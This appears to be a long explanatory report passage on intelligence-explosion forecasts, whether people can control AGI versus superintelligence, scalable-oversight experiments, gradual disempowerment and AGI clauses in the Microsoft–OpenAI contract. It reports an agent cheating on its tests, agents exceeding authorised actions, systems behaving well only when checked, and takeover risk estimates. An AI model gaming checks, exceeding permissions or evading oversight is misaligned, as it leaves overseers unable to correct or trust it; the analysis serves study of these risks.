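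Large gains in S may also bring more modest gains in capability. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each 2.7-fold increase in training efficiency adds about 6.5 points to a model's score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, or about 4.5 points per doubling. Software 1,000 times better would therefore add about 45 points. That is between three and four times the 12.5-point gap between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5, which were released less than a year apart. Nobody knows whether that would be enough for ASI, and the relationship may not hold so far beyond current models.

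### Harder ideas against more researchers

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that the case for an intelligence explosion depends on intelligence growing at an accelerating rate for a long time. He thinks supporters have given far too little evidence for such a very strong assumption. One of his main reasons for expecting diminishing returns is that researchers find the easy ideas first.

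There is good evidence that progress takes more research effort over time. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues, found that keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. It found a similar pattern in agriculture and medicine.

But this finding doesn't show that r is below 1. An 18-fold increase in researchers is a little over four doublings. Over the same four decades or so, the number of transistors doubled about 20 times, so r for chips was nearly 5. Progress still didn't explode, because better chips don't turn into chip researchers. Companies had to hire and train people, and the number of researchers grew slowly. If chips had been able to do the research, the same figures would have implied rapid acceleration.

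The comparison with AI isn't exact, because Bloom and his colleagues measured all research spending, on both equipment and people. Chan and colleagues explain that r is lower when only the number of researchers grows, as would happen if AI improved its own software on a fixed stock of chips. Still, everyone in the debate accepts that ideas get harder to find, so Thorstad's objection has to be about how fast this happens.

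Copying an AI that can do research could enormously increase the number of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one set of tests, AI agents used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, within the paper's range of 2 million to 200 million, while leading AI companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that an expert-level AI would cost no more to run than present models and that the company used all of this capacity for research.

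Twenty million researchers are useful only if there are enough different things for them to do at once. The economist Phil Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, compares research with manufacturing. A second factory doubles a company's output even if it makes the same product, but a second team that writes the same paper adds almost nothing. Some steps also have to wait for others. However many engineers join a robot factory, they can't double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test each possible improvement before trying the next.

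Trammell therefore adds a third quantity to the model, the technology for dividing up research and combining the results, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents. If this technology improves at least as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the standard result holds. If it improves more slowly than that, but still faster than AI itself, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it grows only at an ordinary exponential rate, automation may make progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

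AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than human ones, because new copies can start with everything the others have learned. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time gain. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more cheaply, to see when extra agents start duplicating one another's work. Until somebody runs this test, even a reliable estimate that r is above 1 would not be enough to predict an intelligence explosion.

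### Limits on chips and experiments

AI researchers also have to test their ideas, which takes computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing power in 2024 for final training runs. Most of the rest went to experiments.

Suppose a laboratory has enough computing power for 100 trial runs a month, and each has to be 1% of the size of a full training run to give a reliable answer. If it replaces 1,000 human researchers with a million AI ones, it will have many more ideas, but it can still test only 100 of them a month. More efficient software doesn't necessarily help, because if training becomes twice as efficient, the laboratory will want to train a model that is effectively twice as large. Each trial then has to be effectively twice as large too, so the laboratory can still run only 100.

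Chan and colleagues accept that if experiments must grow in proportion to full training runs, the limited data suggest that a software explosion on fixed hardware isn't possible. But they think it is unclear whether experiments must grow this way. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and better theory might let them do this more often. Better researchers would also choose better experiments. However, some discoveries bring large gains only with a lot of computing power. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, brings relatively small gains without it. A laboratory with a fixed number of chips might miss a similar discovery or be unable to use it.

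The parts of the work that AI can't improve also limit progress. Suppose training has two stages that each use half the computing power, and AI reduces what the second stage needs by a factor of 100. The total falls by just under half, and the first stage then accounts for 99% of it, so further improvements to the second stage would save very little. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a growth spurt, because progress speeds up for a time and then slows unless AI learns to improve the first stage as well.

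Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) answer in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* that such bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough. This is a mathematical result about what could happen. Chan and colleagues note that nobody has good data on which tasks will be hard to automate or how much those tasks will hold back the rest.

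### How would anyone know that a new AI was better?

Repeated improvement also needs a reliable way to tell which changes are improvements. People can provide one below human level, just as a mathematician who knows the answers can mark a student's homework. The evaluation problem is that, far above human level, nobody can write the answer key, and people may struggle to produce examples worth learning from.

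A slightly unreliable test can do a lot of damage. Suppose an AI proposes 100 changes to its successor, of which ten would really help. The test passes 90% of the helpful changes and 20% of the useless ones. The successor then gets nine helpful changes and 18 useless ones, so two-thirds of the changes don't help. If some of those make its judgment worse, it will be worse at choosing changes in the next round. A test that never passed a useless change would avoid this. Lean comes close to being such a test for mathematical proofs, but the closest thing to a test of foreign policy advice may be waiting ten years to see how it turns out.

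A system that improves by passing tests can also learn to cheat on them, as one agent did in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments. If the system is more capable than the people checking it, they are less likely to notice.

People can sometimes recognise progress without knowing the right answer. Winning more games showed that AlphaZero was improving at chess. AI research has some similar measures. For example, people can check whether a new method reaches the same test score with half the computing power, even if its inventor is smarter than they are. Chan and colleagues think this makes AI research a favourable case for self-improvement, because agents can quickly test changes to their own methods.

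The evaluation problem therefore may not stop the feedback loop, but it could affect what the loop produces. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help AI improve algorithms from the broad capabilities that matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research, so algorithms could improve faster and faster while broad capabilities did not. The resulting system might be extraordinary at programming and mathematics but no better at diplomacy than a good diplomat, in which case it would not be an ASI.

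AI research has the same difficulty. Checking whether a new architecture is better takes far more resources than checking whether a change makes a model run faster. AI will probably help more with speed, even if architecture matters more in the long run. Cunningham and colleagues allow that narrow progress might spread to other fields. A system optimizing only for a test score might discover how to learn from very few examples and keep learning during use, which would help in almost every field.

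### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues try to work out whether AI progress would now accelerate even if the number of human researchers and the supply of chips stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. It happens if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

1. The return to research, which they put at about 1, because the efficiency of algorithms and the main inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year.
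2. The proportional increase in research effort when AI gains one point on Epoch AI's index, which nobody has measured properly.
3. The points gained from each 2.7-fold improvement in algorithms, which is about 6.5.

The second number therefore has to be more than 1 / 6.5, or about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so adopting Opus 4.8 would have to raise the productivity of Anthropic's research by more than about 15%.

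The actual figure seems to be lower. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points. In a survey, the company's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive, or about 9% more productive per point. A gain of 15% per point would have made them more than nine times as productive. The fourfold estimate is also very likely too high, and the effect on research is smaller still, because research requires chips as well as people. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop was not yet sustaining itself, but was probably getting stronger.

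The threshold is less certain than the comparison suggests, because it depends on how fast algorithms are improving. One estimate they cite, which counts every stage of training, is tenfold a year. If that is right and the other inputs are unchanged, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below their generous estimate of the present effect. Another estimate, of 2.5-fold a year for the first stage of training at the largest scale, raises the threshold to about 18%.

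An average over 16 points also hides any recent change. In the informal polls at Anthropic, staff reported about twice as much benefit from a new internal model as they had from Claude Mythos 5. If the new model was no more than five points better, the benefit grew by at least about 15% per point. Those polls are too weak to show that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, but a reliable measurement of the same kind would be very informative.

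Chan and colleagues consider what would happen after full automation. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They use Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's historical estimates of r, which have central values between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI research. If r stayed in this range and nothing else limited progress, the pace of progress would increase tenfold in about 17 months, so that a year's progress at the present rate would take about five weeks.

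For two of the three fields, though, the range of plausible values includes numbers below 1. The estimates also come from a period when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from more chips. Leaving out improvements made after a model's initial training would bias the estimates downward. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research organisation Forethought, similarly finds that AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown.

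The 17-month figure also depends on how much faster research goes when the number of researchers doubles. The simple formula for S assumes that it goes twice as fast, but the averages that Chan and colleagues use imply about 2.6 times as fast. This is surprising, because they warn that extra researchers may duplicate one another's work. With the same r and the same first doubling of 4.5 months, the tenfold increase takes about 23 months if doubling the researchers doubles the pace, and about 44 months if it raises the pace by only 41%. Progress still accelerates in both cases, but society would have about a third longer to react in the first and about 2.6 times as long in the second.

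AI could also create feedback loops outside software, by helping to design better chips and by earning money that companies spend on building more of them. Davidson and colleagues model research in several sectors of the economy, where progress in each sector helps the others and higher output funds more research. In a simple simulation based on recent trends, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research elsewhere leads to a singularity within six years. The singularity is the point at which the equations give an infinite answer, so the result is best read as a sign of very fast growth, not as a forecast for the sixth year.

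In *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, Forethought estimates a roughly 50% chance that the software loop could sustain acceleration by itself, compared with 65% for the chip technology loop and 80% for the chip production loop. The loops it considers more reliable are also slower, because companies have to build factories.

These estimates are only partly independent, because the papers share researchers and a small amount of data. Tom Davidson and Anton Korinek worked on the Chan paper and the innovation-network model, Basil Halperin worked on that model and the Cunningham paper, and Whitfill worked on the estimates of r and the Cunningham paper. A mistake in the shared data would affect several results at once.

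Forecasters disagree a good deal. Cunningham and colleagues report an August 2025 survey in which the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) gave 8%. In May 2026, Clark put the chance that an AI could build its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028 at 60%. The references in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) list a November update from the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

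Most of these estimates start from full automation of AI research, which is different from AGI. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* argues that self-amplifying progress depends on the strength of the feedback and the difficulty of further research, and need not begin at any particular level of capability. It could begin before acceleration is visible, while AI is still far below human level at most tasks other than AI research. AGI might also fail to start it, if the AGI were too expensive to run in large numbers or had too few chips for its experiments.

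## Why human control might change at the line

The usual definitions of AGI and ASI don't mention control, so the claim that people can control AGI but perhaps not ASI needs a separate argument.

For example, a hospital physicist who plans radiotherapy with AI has control if she can check each plan before treatment, correct the software if it aims the beam badly, and switch it off. According to Aguirre's *Control Inversion* (2025), people have meaningful control of a system if they can understand what it does, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency.

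### The argument in steps

The argument goes roughly like this:

1. People control a system by checking its work, correcting it and stopping it.
2. If its results are beyond human understanding, people can't check them properly.
3. If it changes itself, it may lose properties that people checked earlier.
4. If it works very fast or in very many copies, people have less time to correct or stop it.
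5. People therefore come to rely on other AIs to evaluate the system, and on its dispositions, meaning how it tends to behave when nobody is checking.
6. People can't easily check the evaluators or the dispositions either, so they are trusting the system more than controlling it.

New knowledge makes a system's work harder to check. If the radiotherapy software suggests an odd arrangement of beams, the physicist can calculate the dose each organ would get and approve the plan without knowing how the software found it. But if the plan relies on a fact about tumours that no person knows, she can't check that fact by calculation. She must either trust the software or wait to see what happens to patients.

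Self-improvement makes old checks less reliable. Suppose the hospital tests the software thoroughly, and the software then rewrites itself 50 times. If each revision has a 99% chance of preserving a safety property, the chance that the property survives all 50 is about 61%. The figure would be the same if human engineers made the revisions. The risk comes from changes that nobody retests, and self-improvement adds to it mainly by making changes more frequent and harder to follow.

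Speed and the number of copies could make an AI system harder to control even without new knowledge or self-improvement. If an operator takes ten minutes to notice a problem and stop a system that works at 100 times human speed, one copy will have done nearly 17 hours of human work, and a thousand copies will have done more than eight working years. Stock exchanges already use automatic circuit breakers because trading programs, which are far from AGI, act much faster than people can.

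| What gets harder | Why | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Checking results | People can't understand them | New knowledge |
| Relying on earlier checks | The system has changed since | Self-improvement, or frequent updates by people |
| Correcting or stopping it in time | It is fast, or there are many copies | Neither |
| Checking the AI evaluators | They may be as hard to understand as the system | Neither directly |

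*Superintelligence cannot be contained*, a 2016 paper on the limits of computation, summarises Bostrom's division of control methods into two classes. Capability control limits what a system can do, for instance by keeping it on an isolated computer. Motivation selection gives the system goals that people would want it to have. As systems become harder to check and stop, people have to depend more on motivation selection.

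A disposition is difficult to verify. Aguirre compares the problem to a psychopath who knows how other people expect him to behave and does so when it suits him. Training can reward good behaviour, but two systems that behave equally well in training may have different reasons for it. One test would be to give the system a real chance to seize power, but nobody could run that test safely.

### A fern in charge of General Motors

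Anthony Aguirre, of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, makes the best-known case that control will fail. In *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, another chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, he compares a person controlling a superintelligence to a fern controlling General Motors. The company's bylaws might order everyone to do what the fern wants, but the fern is so slow and can do so little that it wouldn't control the company in any meaningful sense, and somebody might eventually rewrite the bylaws.

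The comparison holds even if the AI has good intentions. In a shorter, interactive version, Aguirre imagines a newly created AGI that is completely loyal to its creator, a potted fern. The fern has left some notes and can answer one question a week, so the AGI must make nearly every decision itself. It is aligned with the fern, meaning it wants what the fern wants, but the fern doesn't control it. *Control Inversion* relies heavily on this distinction between alignment and control.

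A second comparison is to a company whose human chief executive experiences time at 1/50th of the speed of everyone else there. If she sleeps for eight hours, her staff get through 400 hours, or ten ordinary working weeks. As Clark (2025) describes it in *Import AI 435*, the staff mean well but can't wait weeks for every signature, so they find ways around her and gradually move decisions to people who can make them in time. Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, finds this quite persuasive.

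*Control Inversion* argues that people trying to control a superintelligence will lose if it resists, because it is faster and better at strategy than they are. Even if it doesn't resist, the paper argues, the gap in speed and complexity makes their control meaningless. It adds that companies are developing AI in a race that rewards them for delegating more to it and spending less on safeguards. The paper concludes that a superintelligence would absorb power from its makers instead of giving it to them, which is the "inversion" of the title.

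Aguirre supports the argument about complexity with Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle from the study of control systems. As he roughly states it, a controller must have as many knobs and dials as the thing it controls has ways to vary. A person has far fewer knobs and dials than an ASI would have ways to vary.

However, the law applies only to variation that affects the outcome being controlled. A thermostat can keep a room at 20 degrees even though countless air molecules are moving in different directions, because it has to control only their average energy. People might similarly control an ASI if they could reduce what matters to them to a few things they can measure. But unlike air molecules, an ASI might learn to satisfy the measurements without doing what people wanted.

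The fern comparison also leaves out some human advantages. Unlike ferns, people can plan, read reports and help design the system they want to control. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, agrees that chimpanzees, if they had the choice, should be careful about building humans. But he points out that people will control many aspects of how they build new intelligent agents and how much power they give them. This advantage is greatest before the system exists, and it shrinks if AI takes over the design of its successors.

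Aguirre concedes that the impossibility of controlling a superintelligence only "approaches" a mathematical fact, and he hopes that a very carefully built system, using methods quite different from today's, could have provable safety properties. He also allows that human-level or even expert-level AI could be manageable, since society already more or less manages many clever, independent people. His case that control would change at ASI therefore depends partly on the claim that AI won't stay at human level for long.

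### When the overseer is weaker

AI companies hope that each generation of AI will help people align the next. Aguirre answers with a longer story about the fern. A first-grader likes its fronds and decides to look after it. The child writes instructions for a second-grader, who writes some for a third-grader, and so on up to a manager and finally the head of General Motors. Every handover may seem to go well, but the company will do what the fern wants only to the extent that its leaders happen to care about ferns.

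Joshua Engels, David Baek and colleagues studied a chain of this kind in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025). They had language models of different strengths play four games in which one model acts as overseer and another tries to mislead or beat it. In the debate game, for example, the two argue for opposite answers in front of a judge. The researchers rated the models' general ability on an Elo scale, the system used for chess players, and measured how performance in each game depended on that ability.

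They then estimated what would happen if a trusted model oversaw a slightly stronger one, which became the trusted overseer of a still stronger one, and so on. When the total gap was 400 Elo points, the chain succeeded about half the time in debate but rarely in the other games. In chess, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten points in every eleven games.

| Game | Estimated success across a 400-point gap |
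|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia (a party game of hidden roles) | 13.5% |
| Finding a hidden flaw in computer code | 10.0% |
| War game | 9.4% |

The rates fall further as the gap widens. With more steps in the chain, each one is smaller and safer, but every step has to work. Ten steps that each succeed 90% of the time will all succeed only about 35% of the time. Engels and colleagues therefore calculate how many steps give the chain the best chance of success, which depends on the game.

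These numbers don't predict how well oversight of an ASI would work. Unlike a Mafia player, real overseers can run the same test thousands of times, inspect a model's weights and retrain it. But the games have definite winners, whereas people overseeing an ASI may never find out that they were wrong. The large difference between debate and the other games suggests that both the method of oversight and the capability gap matter.

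An earlier experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), had a more hopeful result. Two models that had read a story argued for different answers to a question about it. Human judges who hadn't read the story picked the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without the debate. But the judges could have understood the story if they had been allowed to read it, so the experiment tests a gap in information more than a gap in intelligence.

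### Is there a proof that control is impossible?

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, goes further than Aguirre and claims that people can't fully control advanced AI even in principle. He complains that researchers have spent years on the control problem without first showing that it can be solved, which computer scientists normally try to do.

His main argument is a dilemma about what control would mean. He imagines a passenger telling a self-driving car, "Please stop the car!" There are four ways the car might respond:

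- Under explicit control, it stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway.
- Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place.
- Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a toilet and drives to the next rest stop.
- Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order at all, and takes the passenger to the gym because exercise would do them good.

Control of a self-driving car can range from the passenger being in charge, and able to cause a crash, to the car making all the decisions and keeping the passenger healthy. Yampolskiy concludes that no arrangement offers both complete control and complete safety, because people who stay in control can give foolish or malicious orders, and an AI that can overrule those orders has taken control from them.

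That seems right, but the dilemma doesn't require a superintelligence, since a good taxi driver also refuses to stop in the middle of a motorway. Most passengers would be happy with the implicit version, which gives up a little control for a lot of safety. Yampolskiy answers that even a small remaining risk is unacceptable when the possible harm is human extinction, and he thinks the best people can achieve is "Safer AI". That standard is demanding, and proving that nobody can meet it would not show that every attempt at control will fail.

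He also considers only the hardest case, a recursively self-improving superintelligence. He reasons that a method that works there would work for anything simpler. But a method could fail for such a system and still work for an AGI. Yampolskiy gives a program for noughts and crosses as an example of an AI that people can verify line by line and fully control. His argument is almost no help in finding the point between that program and an ASI where control fails.

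*Superintelligence cannot be contained* argues that no checker could tell, for every program, whether running it would ever harm people. If such a checker existed, you could add a harmful act to the end of any harmless program, so that the harm happened only if the program finished. The checker's answer would then reveal whether the original program ever finishes. Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine this for every program.

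The proof is sound, but it doesn't depend on the program being intelligent, so it applies equally to ordinary software such as a payroll system. Engineers work around this limit by writing programs that are easier to check, and they can refuse to run any they haven't verified. An ASI might be far too complicated to check this way, but the theorem doesn't show that it would be.

Yampolskiy also collects the opinions of people who think control is possible, including Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped invent a standard method of training models on human feedback. Christiano points out that early failures to solve a problem are weak evidence that it can't be solved, unless they produce a proof of impossibility. Yampolskiy finds no convincing argument in these opinions, but he admits that his own side has mostly lacked proofs too. The evidence so far shows that nobody knows how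 to control an ASI, which is worrying, but it doesn't show that control is impossible.

### Checking without understanding

Some results are very hard to find but easy to verify. Factoring a 600-digit number into two large primes may be beyond every computer on Earth, but a laptop can check the factors in an instant by multiplying them. Formal proofs are similar, and specialists certified Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis although nobody understood it. New knowledge therefore doesn't always make a system's work harder to check.

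Formal verification works when people can state exactly what they want. They can sometimes prove that a small program will never write to a certain file. To prove that a program will never harm anyone, they would first have to define harm mathematically and model everything the program might affect. *Control Inversion* accepts that formally verified systems might offer a path to a superintelligence that people control, if developers expanded the systems' abilities gradually and with extreme care. But this would require reversing current priorities almost completely.

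People also govern experts without understanding their work. Most patients couldn't check an anaesthetist's calculations, so they rely on licences, second opinions, records of how earlier patients fared, and the anaesthetist's knowledge that a serious mistake could end a career. A government minister who has no training in virology, and is less clever than the virologists, can still ask two rival groups of them to review each other's advice.

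The same methods could work reasonably well for an AGI. A hospital could have models from three different developers review each treatment plan, and compare their records over thousands of patients. But institutions can control experts partly because experts need a salary, fear disgrace and disagree with one another in public. AI systems may have nothing comparable to lose, and copies of one model do not give independent opinions. Human experts also work at about the same speed as their supervisors, while an AGI might work much faster.

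The comparison is even weaker for an ASI, which Genewein and colleagues define as a system that outperforms tens of thousands of coordinated experts. There might therefore be no rival group of people able to give a useful second opinion. *Keep the Future Human* compares dealing with a superintelligence to negotiating with a more advanced civilisation. Rival superintelligences could review one another, but people would then have to work out which to believe.

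### Capability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a more intelligent system won't automatically be harder to control. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish capability from power, by which they mean the ability to change one's environment. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, but modern knowledge, tools and technology give them the power to alter the planet's climate.

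On this view, people should worry less about how capable an AI is and more about what they let it do. A system that can design a power station is very capable, but it has little power if it has no money, no staff and no permission to send messages. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend safeguards that engineers already use in other fields, such as giving each system only the access it needs, monitoring it, and installing automatic cut-outs. They expect overseeing AI to become a growing share of human work.

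Carlsmith also thinks it's debatable whether intelligence best explains human control over other species. But he adds that AI agents could also form groups and invent technology, perhaps better than people can. A capable system may therefore be able to acquire the things that give people their power, perhaps by earning money or persuading somebody. It may not need to do either, because people have good commercial reasons to hand those things over. For example, an AI that designs power stations is more useful if it can send messages.

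The distinction between capability and power shows that human control doesn't depend on capability alone. Two copies of the same AGI could differ completely in how well people control them if one drafts reports and the other runs the electricity grid. But every organisation that uses the system has to keep limiting its power, and one careless organisation may be enough to cause serious harm.

### Would an AI trust its own successor?

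In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, starts from Bostrom's story of an AI that makes paperclips and eventually converts everything on Earth into them. He asks whether such an AI would want to create something more powerful than itself.

His model is what economists call a jungle economy. There is no trade. Each agent has a certain power, and can take everything that belongs to any weaker agent. Somebody who switches on an AI has a control problem if three conditions hold:

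- The AI's interests differ from those of whoever switched it on.
- The AI wants more resources than that agent and everyone weaker have between them.
- The AI is more powerful than that agent.

The paperclip AI starts with no power. Gans assumes that an AI can improve only by switching on other AIs that specialise in particular tasks, and that gaining power is one of those tasks. To take over the world, the paperclip AI would have to switch on a specialist whose goal is power. But all three conditions would then hold between the paperclip AI and its specialist. The specialist would take everything, including the metal meant for paperclips, and return none of it. A clever enough paperclip AI would foresee this and leave the specialist switched off.

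The argument shows that AIs can face the control problem too. Any AI that finds it hard to give a successor the right goals has a reason to be careful about recursive self-improvement. People who expect an intelligence explosion seldom consider that an AI might decline to take part in one.

However, the conclusion depends on strong assumptions. An AI that could increase its own power directly, without creating a specialist, would have no such reason to hold back, and neither would one that could give its successor exactly its own goals. Passing on its goals may be easier for an AI than for people, since it could start from a copy of itself, whereas people can't write down their values precisely enough to program them. A reckless AI, or one that misjudged its successor, might go ahead anyway.

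The model also leaves out the fact that people currently decide when to train a more capable AI. An AI that had doubts about its successor might be unable to stop them. Gans claims only to narrow the circumstances in which a catastrophe could happen. His argument gives some reason to doubt that AGI would hurry to turn itself into ASI, but much less reason to think that people would keep control if it did.

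### Does the change wait for ASI?

Several conditions in the control argument already hold for systems well short of ASI. Nobody fully understands the Riemann proof. OpenAI's researchers could not have read everything that 10,000 agents wrote about fluids in 88 hours, so they used another AI to pick out the useful parts. At Anthropic, human review of code is already a bottleneck. In each case, people still chose the project and could have stopped it, but they checked only part of the work.

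In 2026, AI agents far below any usual standard for ASI also went beyond what their developers had authorised. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, treat this as evidence about how people might lose control of more capable agents.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that he believed no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). He was warning about the pace of progress more than any particular level of capability. A joint statement that Clark reproduces similarly warns that, with automated AI research, capabilities could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems".

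Conversely, an ASI might be easier to control in some respects than a less capable system. If its weights were frozen, earlier checks on the model would remain valid. If it ran as a single slow copy used only to write proofs for Lean to check, people could verify its work and would have time to switch it off. This would waste much of its ability, and its developers would be under pressure to loosen the restrictions. But the example shows a system's level of performance doesn't determine how well people can control it.

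The gap between a system and its overseers seems to matter more. A manager may have very little control over an AGI that works at 100 times human speed, but might have a lot with good AI monitors. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, bases a plan on this. According to Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism*, Barak wants people to stay in control by using AI monitoring, and to keep well-aligned AIs ahead of misaligned ones so that the misaligned ones are never capable enough to endanger the world.

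Barak thinks the world is not on course to manage this. Mowshowitz doubts that the plan is much more than improving present methods step by step and hoping. He adds that it would also need a limit on the speed of progress, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one. The monitors would presumably have to improve at least as fast as the systems they watch, because in the games that Engels and colleagues studied, oversight becomes less likely to succeed as the gap in capability between the two grows.

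An intelligence explosion would open such a gap quickly. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano, who headed safety at the US government's main AI agency until 2026, thinks people would quite probably lose control of their newest AI systems partway through a rapid explosion that ended in superintelligence. He personally estimates the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if developers build AI as fast as they can. The loss of control he describes could come before or after the system meets any definition of ASI.

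Recursive self-improvement is more closely connected to loss of control than ASI itself is. If AI took 30 years to reach superhuman performance, people would have time to test each model, build monitors and learn from mistakes. If it took one year, an oversight method might be out of date before anyone finished testing it.

### Control that people give away

People can also lose control without any AI resisting them. Aguirre describes a chief executive whose rivals all use AGI advisers that make faster and better decisions than people do. She adopts one too, and its advice is consistently good. She can't follow most of its reasoning, and checking it would only slow her down. Eventually, her job consists of approving whatever it recommends.

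Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend this to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over these roles one at a time, the institutions have less reason to serve human interests, even if nobody plans this and no single AI seizes control. Governments funded mainly by oil are a partial comparison, because some are less responsive to citizens whose taxes they don't need.

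The process can reinforce itself. A company that profits from AI can spend some of that money on lobbying for rules that favour AI, and on media that make those rules popular. People would find it harder to reverse each change because the institutions they would use to do so would have changed too. They would also lose skills, so the hospital might still be able to switch off its planning software but no longer have a physicist who could plan a treatment without it.

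A large number of cheap, reliable AGIs would be enough for all of this to happen, without superintelligence, self-improvement or new knowledge, and weaker systems could replace people in many jobs. It also doesn't require misaligned AI in the usual sense. Each system could do exactly what its user asked, and the combined result could still be a society that most of the users didn't want.

People disagree about whether good personal AIs would prevent this. A LessWrong commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* argues that the problem would largely go away if everybody had an AI that accepted correction, represented their interests and managed their property. The commenter thinks Kulveit and colleagues disagree, but isn't sure whether they doubt that everyone would get such an AI or think that people would lose power even with one.

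Pensioners are some evidence for the optimistic side. They do little paid work and have much less power than the rest of society, but the law protects their savings and most of them live securely. However, pensioners can vote, and the people who enforce the law have parents and expect to grow old themselves. AI systems that ran the courts and banks would have neither reason to protect humans, so people would have to build another reason into the systems or keep doing enough of the work themselves.

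## Where companies, governments and campaigns set their thresholds

Until April 2026, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended partly on whether OpenAI had built AGI. The rules that could make an AI company slow down or stop now mostly concern self-improvement or computing power. Campaigners and politicians prefer the word "superintelligence", but in the United States the word's main legal effect so far has been on what federal agencies call AI.

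### AGI in a contract

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI by its ability to outperform people at "most economically valuable work", according to a survey of AGI definitions by METR. The survey also quotes a similarly practical definition from 1997, under which AGI could be used in nearly any industrial or military operation that otherwise needs human intelligence.

"Most" is hard to apply because the Charter doesn't specify whether to count jobs or pay. In an economy with 60 clerks who earn $30,000 each and 40 surgeons who earn $200,000 each, an AI that outperforms all the clerks and none of the surgeons would be better than people at 60% of the jobs, but those jobs account for only 18% of the pay.

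If another project that shares OpenAI's values and takes safety seriously comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years. OpenAI would make all these judgments itself, so the promise is difficult for anyone else to enforce.

The agreement with Microsoft had more definite consequences. An earlier version reportedly used a definition like the Charter's. The systems also had to generate returns of about $100 billion for early investors, according to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, which cites reporting by The Information. Accountants can measure returns, but they are a poor guide to intelligence. A company could earn that much from a popular chatbot that fell well short of AGI, or build an AGI and lose money on it.

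In October 2025 the companies changed who would decide. If OpenAI declared that it had built AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim, as Microsoft (2025) announced. A good deal depended on the answer:

- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property would last until AGI, as would the exclusive right of Azure, its cloud service, to offer OpenAI's models to other software developers.
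- Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.
- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to build AGI before any declaration, it would have to stay within limits on computing power.

TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* describes the last two terms. Microsoft's rights to models and products depended less on when AGI arrived, because they ran through 2032 and covered models built after AGI.

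The panel made sense because an early declaration of AGI would have suited OpenAI and a late one Microsoft. In a history of the clause, Willison quotes a February 2026 joint statement in which the companies confirmed that the contract's definition of AGI and the process for verifying it had not changed. They dropped the clause two months later, according to iClarified's *Microsoft and OpenAI Revise Partnership, Remove AGI Clause and Exclusivity* (2026).

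OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra a little over four months after that. Under the old terms, a formal declaration that Astra was AGI would have gone to the panel, whose decision could have ended the revenue sharing. By September, Greg Brockman could suggest that AGI had arrived without putting the revenue sharing at risk.

### Self-improvement in company safety rules

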